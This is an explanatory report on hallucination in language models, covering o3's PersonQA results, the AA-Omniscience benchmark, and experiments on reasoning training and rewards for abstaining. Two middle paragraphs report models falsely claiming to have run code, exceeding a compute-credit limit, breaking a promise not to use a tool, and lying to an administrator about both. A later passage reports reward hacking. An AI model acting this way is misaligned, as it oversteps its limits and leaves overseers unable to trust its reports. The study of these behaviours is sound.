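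o3 gave 12 more right answers than o1 but also 17 more wrong ones, so its additional attempts were in effect right 41% of the time. Whether that is an improvement depends on how heavily wrong answers are penalized. If only right answers count, o3 scores 59 and o1 scores 47. With a penalty of 1 point for each wrong answer, o3 scores 26 and o1 scores 31. The two tie at a penalty of about 0.7 points, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of 41%.

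OpenAI says that o3 "tends to make more claims overall", and so makes both more accurate claims and more inaccurate ones. This agrees with the arithmetic, but it doesn't explain why a model trained to reason for longer would attempt questions that its predecessor declined. OpenAI wrote that more research was needed to understand the cause.

OpenAI attributes o4-mini's result to its size, saying that smaller models know less about the world and tend to hallucinate more. Less knowledge explains the 36% accuracy but not the number of attempts. The model attempted 84 of every 100 questions, compared with 63 for o1, even though it knew fewer of the answers. A model that recognized the gaps in its knowledge would have declined more often than o1.

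OpenAI considered the effect minor on SimpleQA, where the hallucination rate rose only from 44% to 51%. One reason for the small rise is that o1 already attempted 91% of the questions, leaving few for o3 to guess at. But the tradeoff was worse there. By OpenAI's rounded figures, o3 got two more questions right per hundred and seven more wrong.

### False statements about the model's own work

PersonQA compares answers with known facts about people, so it does not cover false statements that a model makes about its own actions. The nonprofit research lab Transluce looked for such statements in *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model*, published in April 2025. The version Transluce tested had no access to tools, but it often claimed to have run code. When a user asked for a large prime number, the model gave a number that was not prime and said it had checked it with a program.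 When the user pointed out the error, the model blamed a copying mistake. In another conversation, it said it had run code on a MacBook Pro outside ChatGPT.

Transluce listed several possible causes that apply to language models in general. Pretrained models hallucinate anyway. Later training may reward answers that sound confident, or teach a model to go along with whatever the user assumes, such as that it ran some code. A model trained with tools may also behave oddly when it has none. But Transluce found that OpenAI's reasoning models made these claims more often than GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which do not reason in this way, so it proposed two further causes specific to the reasoning models:

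- Developers may train reasoning models mainly on problems where only a correct final answer earns a reward. Admitting that a problem is out of reach then earns nothing, while a guess sometimes pays.
- OpenAI removes the chain of thought from earlier turns of a conversation. When the user asks how the model reached an answer, the model no longer has its own reasoning to consult, and it may invent a plausible account.

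Transluce had no access to OpenAI's training process, so these explanations remained hypotheses. Only the reward explanation could account for the PersonQA results, because a missing chain of thought matters when a user asks a follow-up question, and PersonQA scores a single answer. Kalai, Nachum, Vempala and Zhang make a similar argument about tests that give no credit for "I don't know", but the reward explanation concerns the reward during training, which acts on the model directly.

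The o3 card also reports related tests by Apollo Research, an organization that tests models for deception. Apollo gave models a goal and strongly nudged them to follow it. In one test, the model had 100 compute credits and was told not to change that limit. It raised the limit to 500, and when an administrator later asked about the unusual usage, it said that it had stayed within the original limit and made up another explanation. In another test, o3 promised not to use a certain tool and then used it. These cases look more like deception than faulty memory, but either way they mislead a reader who trusts the model's report of its own work. OpenAI advised everyday users to be aware of such discrepancies between what the models say and do.

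### A test that penalizes guessing

The o3 card reports accuracy and hallucination rate separately. AA-Omniscience, Artificial Analysis's closed-book test, combines them in a single score. Jackson and colleagues built it from 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. They chose these fields partly for their share of US wages (44%) and partly because people in them already use language models. The questions are much closer to professional work than those in PersonQA. For example, a model must give the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place, or name the county that contained the farm at issue in a 1963 Arkansas Supreme Court case.

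An agent running on GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources, then revised or discarded the faulty ones. It replaced "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?", which has many answers, with a version that specifies a 2020 Privy Council case. It discarded a question about when the Python documentation was last modified, because the date isn't a fact about Python itself. Jackson and colleagues also tested the questions on models from many developers to make sure the final set was hard enough. They acknowledge that using GPT-5 to write the questions may favor models from the same family, and that most of the sources come from English-speaking countries.

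The instructions tell each model to reply with just the answer, and to make it clear if it doesn't know, because that is better than a wrong answer. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash then grades the reply as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted. For the coal question, the correct answer is 24.8, and 25 is partly correct.

The grader treats expressed doubt more leniently than SimpleQA does. In one of its sample replies, the model says it does not know who first proposed a certain thought experiment in philosophy, but that it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet. The grader has to mark this reply as not attempted. Its instructions are less consistent on numbers. If the reference answer is 100 million, a reply of 100.2 million is correct, but if the reference answer is 28 million, a reply of 28.1 million is only partly correct. The effect on the rankings is probably small, but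 partly correct answers count toward the denominator of the hallucination rate and not the numerator, so having many of them lowers a model's rate.

The main score is the Omniscience Index:

index = 100 × (right − wrong) ÷ all questions

AA-Omniscience deducts as much for a wrong answer as it adds for a right one, so answering raises a model's expected score only when its chance of being right is above 50%. The models are told that abstaining is better than being wrong, but not by how much. A model that answers only when it is 90% sure follows that instruction as faithfully as one that answers at 51%, but the scoring favors the second. Kalai and his colleagues asked for tests that state the threshold in the question, which AA-Omniscience does not do.

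Jackson and colleagues considered halving the penalty because a model that declined every question would score 0, which would have placed it fourth out of the 36 models they tested. The model that declined most often still attempted 42% of the questions, and every other model attempted at least 65%.

### Knowledge and caution in November 2025

At launch, only GPT-5.1, Grok 4 and Anthropic's Claude 4.1 Opus scored above zero, with Claude 4.1 Opus highest at 4.8. The other 33 models gave at least as many wrong answers as right ones. The table shows four models for which Jackson and colleagues reported both accuracy and hallucination rate. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get right. The last two columns are calculated from the first two.

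| | Right | Hallucination rate | Wrong, as a share of all questions | Wrong, as a share of answers graded right or wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 48% | 31% | 46% |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | 39% | 50% |
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 81% | 49% | 56% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | 22% | 58% |

The word in parentheses is a setting that controls how much a model reasons before it answers.

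GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 answered the same share of questions correctly, but GPT-5 gave about ten more wrong answers per hundred because it more often answered when it didn't know. Artificial Analysis also found that models with higher scores on its index of general capability did not reliably hallucinate less. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024 without the reasoning training that later models receive, had a hallucination rate of 51%. It scored higher on the Omniscience Index than newer and generally stronger models such as Kimi K2 Thinking. Among models with published sizes, larger ones answered more questions correctly but did not consistently hallucinate less.

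Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, knew little on PersonQA but, unlike o4-mini, declined most of the questions it could not answer. This gave it the lowest hallucination rate of the 36 models. (The paper gives the rate as 26%, while the launch announcement gives 28% in one place and 26% in another.) The answers it did give were still unreliable. Of those the grader marked right or wrong, about 58% were wrong (last column), roughly the same share as for GPT-5.

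Results also varied by subject. Claude 4.1 Opus led in law, software engineering and the humanities, GPT-5.1 in business, and Grok 4 in health and science. A model's overall hallucination rate therefore averages over fields where it may do much better or worse.

### A higher rate and fewer errors

In April 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 57% accuracy on AA-Omniscience with a hallucination rate of 86%, five points higher than GPT-5's. Unlike in the o3 episode, the newer model was wrong on a smaller share of all questions than the older one. GPT-5.5 failed to give the right answer on 43% of the questions and answered wrongly on 86% of those, so it was wrong on about 37% of all questions.

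| | GPT-5 (high), November 2025 | GPT-5.5, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 39% | 57% |
| Wrong | 49% | 37% |
| Declined or partly right | 12% | 6% |
| Hallucination rate | 81% | 86% |
| Wrong, as a share of answers graded right or wrong | 56% | 39% |

GPT-5.5 gave about 12 fewer wrong answers per hundred questions than GPT-5 because it answered 18 more correctly. It was no better at recognizing questions it could not answer, and it guessed at nearly all of them, slightly more often than GPT-5 did.

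In the same month, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 had a hallucination rate of 36%, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had one of 50%. The rate covers only questions that a model doesn't get right, so Opus 4.7 must have been wrong on less than 36% of all questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro would have given fewer wrong answers than GPT-5.5 if it got more than about 26% of the questions right.

Errors fall slowly if a model improves only by learning more. With a hallucination rate of 86%, GPT-5.5 would have to answer about 94% of the questions correctly before its wrong answers dropped to 5% of the total. The singleton rate describes this slow improvement on obscure facts.

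### Version 1.1 and Google's cautious models

In October 2026, Artificial Analysis replaced the question set. Its results page, *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), lists hallucination rates far below any in the original results. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest, at 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11%. Carbon had the highest index score, now called the net score, at 54.

In version 1.1 of its index, Artificial Analysis removed "saturated" questions, which had become too easy to tell models apart, and it warns that most models therefore score lower than on version 1. Scores from the two versions can't be compared directly. The effect on a single model can be large. Suppose that GPT-5.5 had 57 right answers, 37 wrong ones and 6 others on 100 questions, and that the firm removed 20 questions that GPT-5.5 had answered correctly. The model would then have 37 right and 37 wrong out of 80, and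 its net score would fall from 20 to 0 without any change in the model.

The hallucination rate is less sensitive to this change. In the same example it stays at 86% (37 out of 43) because the formula leaves out questions that a model gets right. If a weaker model had missed some of the removed questions, its rate would rise or fall. So the new question set probably doesn't fully explain the fall from 26%, the lowest rate in November 2025, to 4%, though the two figures aren't strictly comparable.

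Carbon's two published figures are enough to work out how often it was wrong. Let c be the share of all questions it got right and i the share it got wrong. The net score gives c − i = 0.54, and the hallucination rate gives i = 0.11 × (1 − c). Substituting the second into the first gives

c − 0.11 + 0.11c = 0.54, so c = 0.65 ÷ 1.11 ≈ 0.586, and i ≈ 0.046.

Carbon was right on about 59% of the questions and wrong on about 5%. On the remaining 37%, it declined to answer or was partly right. Of the answers graded right or wrong, about 7% were wrong.

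Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, with 68% of the questions right and a net score of 46. It got about 22% wrong, which is the difference between the two figures.

| | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 59% | 68% |
| Wrong | 5% | 22% |
| Declined or partly right | 37% | 10% |
| Hallucination rate | 11% | about 69% |
| Net score | 54 | 46 |

The hallucination rate for Fable 5.1 is calculated from its rounded scores, so it could be a few points higher or lower.

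Carbon and Fable 5.1 compare much as o1 and o3 do, though both know considerably more than those models. Fable 5.1 got about nine more questions right per hundred than Carbon and about 17 more wrong, so about 35% of its additional answers were right. Fable 5.1 is better for someone who wants as many leads as possible and will check every answer, but Carbon is much safer for someone who will act on the answer without checking.

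Anthropic and Google have changed places since the test launched. In November 2025, Anthropic's models had the three lowest hallucination rates, while the rate for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was more than three times Claude 4.5 Haiku's, which puts it at roughly 80% or above. Gemini 3.1 Pro was at 50% by April 2026 and Gemini 4 Carbon at 11% by October. Carbon also had the highest net score, so its lower hallucination rate did not come at the expense of useful answers.

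Argon went further in reducing hallucinations but gave fewer right answers. Its hallucination rate was 4%, and its net score was no higher than 46, since it was not among the top three. It therefore got at most about 48% of the questions right and between 2% and 4% wrong. Per hundred questions, that is at least ten fewer right answers than Carbon and no more than two or three fewer wrong ones. The loss of right answers grows as the hallucination rate approaches zero, as it did in the previous section's example of a perfectly calibrated model.

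Errors in the reference answers also matter more at this level. Jackson and colleagues published no estimate of how many AA-Omniscience questions are faulty. If the share were about 3%, as on SimpleQA, and Carbon attempted the faulty questions as often as the rest, about two of its roughly five wrong answers per hundred could be due to faulty reference answers. The true share may well be higher, because good models keep missing questions with wrong reference answers, so any filter that removes easy questions will leave them in. Unless someone checks the reference answers again, it may be impossible to tell on this test whether Carbon's successors can get from 5% to 1%.

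Developers could also have lowered their models' rates by training on the test. Artificial Analysis has published 600 of the original questions and keeps the rest private. When it launched version 1.1, it compared 86 models' scores on the public and private questions. The correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.991, and models scored on average 0.2 points lower on the public questions. Models trained on the public questions would have scored higher on them, so there is no sign that this happened on any scale. The comparison can't rule out that developers trained their models to abstain on questions of this general type, which would be a legitimate improvement but might carry over poorly to other kinds of request.

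### Invented references

Invented references, the kind of hallucination most familiar to the public, have declined more than errors on the question tests, which ask for single facts. In 2023, Walters and Wilder asked ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, to write short literature reviews and tried to find every work it cited. They found that 55% of the works did not exist. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, sent the same prompts to recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5. These two rarely invented a citation, though some other models still did.

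The citation test was part of a larger project in which Queen and Zou, at Stanford University, repeated the experiments behind 50 widely cited findings about how language models behave. They used 20 models from eight developers, released between July 2024 and September 2026. For each finding, they fitted a trend line to the size of the effect against the models' release dates and used it to estimate the effect at the end of September 2026. They called a finding expired if a fifth or less of the original effect remained. Of the 50 findings, 22 had expired, 17 had weakened, eight had persisted and three had grown stronger.

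Fabricated citations were among the expired findings, but that label alone is weak evidence that the rate is close to zero. A fifth of 55% is 11%, so the finding would still have counted as expired if the trend line had ended with one citation in ten invented. A finding can also expire while the effect remains strong in individual models. The separate case study on references is better evidence. Turner (2026), in *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, a blog post on the work, interprets the case study's results as showing that the best current models are at or approaching zero.

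Models still invented the names of software packages and hallucinated in niche subjects, though less than before. Kalai and Vempala's theory predicts the contrast between references and niche subjects, since the training text usually repeats the details of a published paper but may give a specialized fact only once. Package names fit the theory less well. Widely used packages also appear in many places, so by the same reasoning a model should not have to make one up. Those errors may persist for another reason, such as programmers' requests for which no package exists.

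The retest checks only whether a cited work exists, so it does not measure how often answers are misgrounded. The work is also recent and has not been peer-reviewed, according to UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references*, a summary of *Nature*'s coverage.

Slower publication can leave results out of date. Turner cites a study published in *PLOS One* in April 2026 that compared doctoral students with "generative AI" on exam questions. The AI was GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Queen and Zou found that most of the findings they tested had disappeared or shrunk substantially within 15 months of publication. A hallucination rate in a peer-reviewed journal may therefore describe a model that few people still use. AA-Omniscience's launch results were also out of date within a year.

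## Experiments on reasoning training and thinking time

On PersonQA, o3 gave twice as many wrong answers as o1, but OpenAI changed many things between the two models, so the figures don't show that reasoning training caused the increase. Experiments can isolate the cause by changing one thing at a time. Researchers have tested the same model before and after reinforcement learning, run the same model with different amounts of thinking time, and trained the same model with different rewards. Most of the training experiments use small open-weight models, which anyone can download and retrain. The effects may be stronger or weaker in the much larger models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini.

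### Refusals before and after reinforcement learning

Song, Shi and Zhao (2025) ran the most direct test in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*. They used reinforcement learning to train three of Alibaba's Qwen models and one of Meta's Llama models, each on about 40,000 competition math problems. A correct final answer earned a reward of 1, and anything else earned 0. Every problem came with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model did not know the answer.

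They then tested the models on questions that have no answer, so any answer other than "I don't know" was a hallucination. One set contained 600 math word problems that people had labeled unanswerable. Another contained 1,032 factual questions such as "where are all aliens located?" The last contained 246 competition problems in which OpenAI's o3-mini had removed or blurred a necessary condition. In one, someone erases a number from a set of consecutive positive integers on a blackboard. The problem gives the average of the remaining numbers and asks which number is missing, but omits where the set starts. A model trained in the standard way assumed the set had 18 numbers and answered 37.

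Even before the training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused only 30% of the unanswerable word problems, and afterwards it refused 8%. Refusals fell for all four models on all three sets, and 11 of the 12 refusal rates ended below 10%. Song and colleagues call this drop the hallucination tax.

This happens because of how training uses the reward. In a common version of reinforcement learning, the model writes several replies to the same problem, and training makes each reply more or less likely depending on how its reward compares with the group's average. Suppose a model writes eight replies, of which one is right, three are wrong and four are "I don't know", and only the right reply earns a reward of 1, while the others earn 0. The average reward is 1/8, or 0.125. The right reply is 0.875 above the average, and the other seven, wrong answers and refusals alike, are each 0.125 below it. The four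 attempts get a combined push of 0.875 − 3 × 0.125 = +0.5, and the four refusals get −0.5, so the model learns to attempt more problems. If every problem in the training set has an answer, training never favors refusing.

Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, analyze the same all-or-nothing reward mathematically. Only correct replies produce a training signal, so if the model answers a question correctly with probability p, the signal is large with probability p and zero otherwise. Its average is proportional to p and its variance to p(1 − p), so its standard deviation is √((1 − p)/p) times its average. The standard deviation equals the average when p is 50% and is about 10 times the average when p is 1%, so training on hard questions is erratic.

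Li and Ng also argue that a model has to keep producing varied answers to find the rare right ones, and that varied answers include more false ones. They add that a model that always gives the same wrong answer never earns a reward, so it never gets a signal that would correct it. But a model that always replied "I don't know" would not get a signal either. Their analysis gives good reasons to expect poor training on questions that are hard for the model, but much weaker reasons to expect that the model will give false answers instead of refusing.

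### Pairs of released models

Li and Ng also compared released models with and without reasoning training. In two of their tests, TruthfulQA and the Chinese-language HalluQA, the model answers questions and a second model judges whether each reply is truthful. In the third, HaluEval, the model picks the factual one of two candidate answers to a question. The table shows the share of truthful or correct replies for four pairs of models, with the reasoning model second in each.

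| | TruthfulQA | HaluEval | HalluQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | 53.0% → 45.2% | 70.6% → 51.8% | 59.1% → 51.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct → R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 36.7% → 6.9% | 38.4% → 11.6% | 32.0% → 3.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct → R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 26.4% → 8.8% | 36.7% → 14.6% | 12.2% → 4.6% |
| GPT-4o → o1 | 59.0% → 62.4% | 62.6% → 70.2% | 53.1% → 56.0% |

Li and Ng conclude that models hallucinate far more after large-scale reinforcement learning or training on long chains of thought. The first three pairs fit that conclusion, but the OpenAI pair shows the opposite. Li and Ng list that pair in their results but don't include it in this comparison.

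The two "distilled" models had the largest drops, but reinforcement learning did not directly cause them. DeepSeek made these models by fine-tuning smaller ones to imitate R1's reasoning. Their HaluEval scores are also suspiciously low. Guessing randomly between the two candidate answers would score about 50%, and R1-Distill-Qwen-7B scored 11.6%. Ignorance alone can't produce a score that far below chance. The scoring may not have accepted the format of the model's replies, or something in the prompt may have misled the model. Either way, these drops are weak evidence about how often reasoning models state false facts.

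DeepSeek-V3 and R1 are a better pair to compare, because DeepSeek trained R1 with large-scale reinforcement learning. Li and Ng read 200 HaluEval questions that V3 answered correctly and R1 did not, and traced most of the errors to a false step in R1's reasoning. Because they selected only such cases, their analysis shows how R1 fails but not how often its reasoning corrects an error that V3 would have made.

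### Three stages of one chemistry model

Neither study separates reinforcement learning from the supervised fine-tuning that often comes before it, in which a model learns to imitate worked examples. Li, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Chemical Chain-of-Thought Functions as a Hallucination-Prone Molecular Scratchpad*, measured Chem-R, a model that answers questions about molecules, at each stage of its development. Chemistry suits such measurements because a program can check many claims exactly. If the model's reasoning mentions a carboxylic acid, the program looks for that group of atoms in the question, in the molecule the model gives as its answer, and in the reference answer if there is one. The claim counts as a fabrication if the group appears in none of them.

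Li and colleagues gave the same 16,107 prompts to the model at each stage of training. In the original Llama model, 34.7% of the checkable claims in the reasoning were fabricated. Supervised fine-tuning on chemistry reasoning lowered the rate to 22.1%. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only the final answer left it nearly unchanged, at 22.6%.

Reinforcement learning did essentially no harm in Li and colleagues' experiment, which seems to conflict with the results of both Song and colleagues and Li and Ng. Much of the conflict disappears because the studies measured different things. Song and colleagues counted how often a model declines an impossible question, while Li and colleagues counted false claims made on the way to an answer that the model was always expected to give. Training can make a model stop declining without changing how often its claims are false. Li and Ng's tests are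 closer to measuring false claims, but their pairs of released models differ in more than reinforcement learning, and half of the pairs in the table never went through it.

The effect on refusals has the best support, because it comes from a before-and-after comparison on four models and follows directly from the reward. It also fits the o3 figures, where about half of the additional errors on PersonQA came from attempting more questions. It is much less certain whether reinforcement learning makes a model's attempted answers less accurate.

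### Longer thinking on tasks with a complete answer key

Many reasoning models have a setting that controls how long they think before answering, so researchers can compare different thinking times in the same model, which is cleaner than comparing separate models. *HalluWorld* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) used this setting on questions about small worlds for which a program has a record of every fact. The worlds are a grid of rooms containing objects, doors, fire and rising water; a chess game; and a record of commands and output from a Linux terminal, taken from real software tasks. The model sees part of a world and answers questions about it, and any false answer counts as a hallucination.

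The table gives the share of false answers at each thinking budget. The terminal figures are calculated from the accuracies that Liu and colleagues report.

| Thinking budget | GPT-5.5, grid | Claude Sonnet 4.6, grid | GPT-5.5, terminal | Claude Sonnet 4.6, terminal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.8% | 7.2% | 13.6% | 20.8% |
| Low | 5.0% | 8.1% | 5.1% | 19.7% |
| Medium | 5.0% | 7.7% | 5.9% | 17.8% |
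| High | 4.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 16.1% |
| Highest | not reported | 8.1% | 4.7% | 13.8% |

In the grid world, thinking made no difference to GPT-5.5 and made Sonnet 4.6 slightly worse on average. Sonnet's error rate on questions about objects in plain view fell from 2.8% without thinking to 1.0% at the high setting. But on questions about causes and consequences, such as which tiles will still be passable after the water has risen for several steps, it rose from 19.7% to 27.1% at the highest setting. Liu and colleagues suggest that longer reasoning about future events gives a model more chances to invent an intermediate step. GPT-5.5's error rate on these questions, however, stayed between 24.5% and 25.9% at every budget.

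In the terminal world, by contrast, Sonnet 4.6 improved with every increase in thinking, and GPT-5.5's error rate fell by more than half once it could think. The differences were even larger in chess, where GPT-5.5 was wrong on 48.3% of the questions without thinking and on 0.3% with a medium budget. Sonnet 4.6's error rate fell from 39.7% to 19.8%, and Claude Opus 4.6's from 33.3% to 24.7%.

Part of the gain comes from length limits. By default, a model without thinking had 256 tokens (words or parts of words) for its whole reply, while thinking models had about 16,000 more for thinking. Some of the chess questions require the model to follow a game through dozens of moves without seeing the board, and a model can't write out that many positions in 256 tokens. Liu and colleagues therefore treat the gap between thinking and standard models in the terminal world as an upper limit on the true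 difference in ability. On yes-or-no questions about the current board, GPT-5.5 without thinking was wrong 47.3% of the time, which is close to guessing.

Thinking helps when the model can work out the answer from information it already has, as when DeepSeek-R1 spelled out a word before counting its letters. Mistakes in working out such answers count as hallucinations under the definition that Liu and colleagues use, but they have little in common with an invented date of birth.

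The terminal test also includes questions whose correct answer is "cannot determine", which are closer to the problem of missing facts. The table shows the share of these questions that each model got wrong, either by giving a definite answer or in some other way.

| Thinking budget | GPT-5.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.2% | 41.3% |
| Low | 22.1% | 35.6% |
| Medium | 23.1% | 36.5% |
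| High | 15.7% | 38.5% |
| Highest | 21.4% | 35.6% |

Neither column shows a steady trend. GPT-5.5 did worse with thinking than without it at three of the four budgets, but each figure is based on only about a hundred questions, so a few answers can move it by several points. At the high budget, roughly nine-tenths of GPT-5.5's remaining errors were on these questions, and it got no more than 1% of the questions wrong in any other category. Thinking had nearly eliminated errors in the other categories but had not reduced errors on these questions.

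### Longer thinking about things that do not exist

The HalluWorld questions come with the relevant evidence, but Jung and Gonen (2026), in *PHANTOMBENCH*, tested 21 models from memory on more than 60,000 invented terms and names. They built these by recombining parts of real ones, producing phrases such as "entermolecule chemistry" and "Methods in Intelligent Human", and discarded any that appeared in a text collection of over two trillion tokens. They asked the models whether the thing exists, what it means, and when and where it originated. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash judged the replies, and any reply that did not abstain counted as a hallucination.

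The table gives hallucination rates on a sample of about a thousand invented terms. GPT-OSS-20B is an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, and DeepSeek-R1 32B is one of the distilled models. The last two columns show models that Jung and Gonen class as non-reasoning.

| Question | GPT-OSS-20B, low | GPT-OSS-20B, medium | DeepSeek-R1 32B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
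| Does it exist? | 4.1% | 2.4% | 9.4% | 14.3% | 33.3% |
| What does it mean? | 54.8% | 41.0% | 67.0% | 26.4% | 87.3% |
| When did it originate? | 55.0% | 30.5% | 43.1% | 0.9% | 69.3% |
| Where? | 72.7% | 43.9% | 59.0% | 3.6% | 85.3% |

The reasoning models were good at recognizing an invented term when asked directly, but when a question assumed the term was real, they usually answered as if it were. They did worse on those questions than most of the non-reasoning models, although one non-reasoning model, Google's Gemma 3 12B, did worse than any reasoning model. Jung and Gonen point out that AbstentionBench, a test of unanswerable questions by Kirichenko and colleagues, also found that fine-tuning for reasoning weakens abstention.

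These comparisons are between models from different developers, so they have the same weakness as the comparison of o1 with o3. The two columns for GPT-OSS-20B, however, compare the same model at low and medium thinking settings. Averaged over the four questions, its hallucination rate fell from 47% at low to 29% at medium on invented terms, and from 51% to 42% on invented names of events, places and works.

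More thinking time may not have lowered the hallucination rate as much as these figures suggest. Jung and Gonen count only runs that produced a final answer, and at the medium and high settings the model often kept reasoning until it hit the length limit. If 30 of every 100 runs at medium never finished, and 29% of the other 70 contained a hallucination, there would be about 20 known hallucinations. Had the 30 unfinished runs been allowed to finish, the total could have been anywhere from 20 to 50, and the top of that range is higher than the rate at the low setting.

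Jung and Gonen suggest that thinking might help with factual questions because it helps models recall facts they learned in training, as Gekhman and colleagues (2026) found. Longer thinking can help a model recall a fact it has learned, but an invented term has no fact to recall, and the model still has to conclude from the failed attempt that it should abstain.

Llama 3.1 8B and two small Qwen models were among the best in this test at declining questions about invented terms, but they also declined more questions about common, real terms. Jung and Gonen also examined 64 replies that the judge had marked as abstentions and found that 17% contained a false claim about something related, such as a similar term that the model offered instead.

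### Rewarding "I don't know"

If reinforcement learning makes models refuse less often because refusals are never rewarded, a natural fix is to reward some of them. Song and colleagues replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones, on which only "I don't know" was rewarded. The table compares models after reinforcement learning with and without this change.

| | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B |
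|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unanswerable word problems refused | 1% → 81% | 8% → 85% | 0% → 79% | 0% → 4% |
| Unanswerable factual questions refused | 1% → 94% | 9% → 99% | 1% → 70% | 16% → 35% |
| Grade-school problems right | 90% → 88% | 90% → 85% | 83% → 79% | 80% → 80% |
| 2023 competition problems right | 55% → 47% | 57% → 50% | 15% → 12% | 57% → 47% |

For the three larger models, the change raised refusal rates well above their levels before reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for example, went from refusing 30% of the unanswerable word problems to refusing 85%. The smallest model learned almost nothing from a 10% share and needed 30% before it refused reliably.

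After the training, models usually gave a few fewer correct answers per hundred, and the loss was larger on hard problems. Qwen2.5-7B fell from 55% to 47% on the competition problems, losing about one in seven of its correct answers. That set has only 40 problems, so even averages over eight runs are noisy. The smallest model lost ten points on the same set without learning to refuse, so caution can't explain all of its loss. Mistakes in the training set may also account for some of the lost accuracy. When Song and colleagues checked a sample of the problems that o3-mini had altered, about 13% did not meet their standard for an unanswerable problem, and a model trained on solvable problems labeled unanswerable learns to decline questions it could answer.

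The cost depends on how well a model can tell the two kinds of problem apart. Let u be the share of unanswerable problems in training and p the model's chance of solving a problem that has an answer. If the model can't tell them apart, answering earns (1 − u)p on average and refusing earns u, so it should refuse whenever p is below u/(1 − u):

| Share of unanswerable problems (u) | Refuse when the chance of solving is below |
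|---|---|
| 1% | 1% |
| 10% | 11% |
| 30% | 43% |
| 50% | 100% |

With a share of 50%, such a model would refuse everything and get no solvable problems right. The real models had instead learned to recognize most defective problems. At 50%, Qwen2.5-7B refused about 95% of the unanswerable questions, and its average accuracy on the solvable ones fell from about 55% to 45%. Llama refused 98%, and its accuracy fell from 36% to 25%, a loss of almost a third of its right answers.

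Recognizing a defective problem is a different skill from recognizing a gap in one's own knowledge. Under this reward, a model that declines a solvable problem because it can't solve it gets 0, the same as for a wrong answer. PersonQA questions all have answers, so the reward gives a model no reason to decline the ones it doesn't know. Song and colleagues argue that the models did learn the limits of their knowledge, because the refusals carried over from math to factual questions. But the factual questions in that test are unanswerable, and the solvable questions used to measure any loss in performance were all math or physics problems. A model that had become reluctant to answer any factual question would have scored just as well. Kalai and colleagues propose a penalty for wrong answers that also applies to questions with answers, so it would give models a reason to decline the ones they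 don't know.

### Rewarding claims that check out

A developer can also reward accuracy directly by having a program check the claims a model makes, but the model can raise its score in unhelpful ways, which developers call reward hacking. Researchers at Meta and the University of Washington report in *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) that when they used an automatic factuality score as the reward, their model learned to give less detailed or less relevant answers.

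They then combined three measures in one reward: the share of claims that are true, the amount of detail, and the answer's relevance to the question. On six tests that call for long answers, the hallucination rate fell by an average of 23.1 percentage points and the answers became 23% more detailed, so the model did not lower the rate by making fewer claims.

Li and Ng checked the facts in the chain of thought during training on 2,000 questions that require combining several facts. A checking model compared each sentence of the reasoning with relevant Wikipedia passages and scored it 1 if the passages supported it, −1 if they contradicted it and 0 if they did neither. The reward combined the average of these scores with the score for the final answer. The method also adjusts each sentence separately, so training discourages a sentence that contradicts the evidence even if the final answer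 is right, and encourages sentences that the evidence supports even if the final answer is wrong. A confidently wrong model, which would otherwise never get a training signal, is now penalized for its false sentences.

With this reward, Qwen2.5-7B gave truthful replies to 58.4% of the TruthfulQA questions, up from 38.2% before training. Its score rose from 48.0% to 83.0% on HaluEval and from 35.7% to 75.5% on a set of 500 math problems. These gains combine the effects of reinforcement learning and the new reward, because the comparison is with the untrained model. Li and Ng also trained a version that was rewarded only for its final answer. The version whose sentences were checked scored higher throughout training on both math and HaluEval.

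This is strong evidence that reinforcement learning need not increase hallucination, but about 42% of the TruthfulQA replies were still untruthful. Li and Ng also varied the amount of factual training data. The HaluEval score improved with up to 2,000 questions, but results were mediocre with 4,000 and 8,000.

The chemistry study found the largest reduction. After answer-only reinforcement learning, 22.6% of Chem-R's checkable claims were fabricated. Li and colleagues continued training the model with a reward based on checking its claims, and the rate fell to 4.3% with no measurable loss on the chemistry tasks.

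Their reward adds up four parts. A well-formatted reply earns up to 0.1, a right answer up to 0.4, a low score on an overall measure of hallucination up to 0.4, and naming groups of atoms that are really there up to another 0.4. The decisive rule is that a right answer earns its 0.4 only if the reasoning contains no fabricated claim. Consider a model that has to find a molecule from a description. It gives the right answer in the right format and names five groups correctly, which earns the maximum of 1.3. If it also names a sixth group that isn't there, the second, third and fourth parts behave as follows:

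| | No fabricated claim | One fabricated claim, without the rule | One fabricated claim, with the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Right answer | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Low hallucination score | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| Groups named correctly | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Total | 1.30 | 1.22 | 0.82 |

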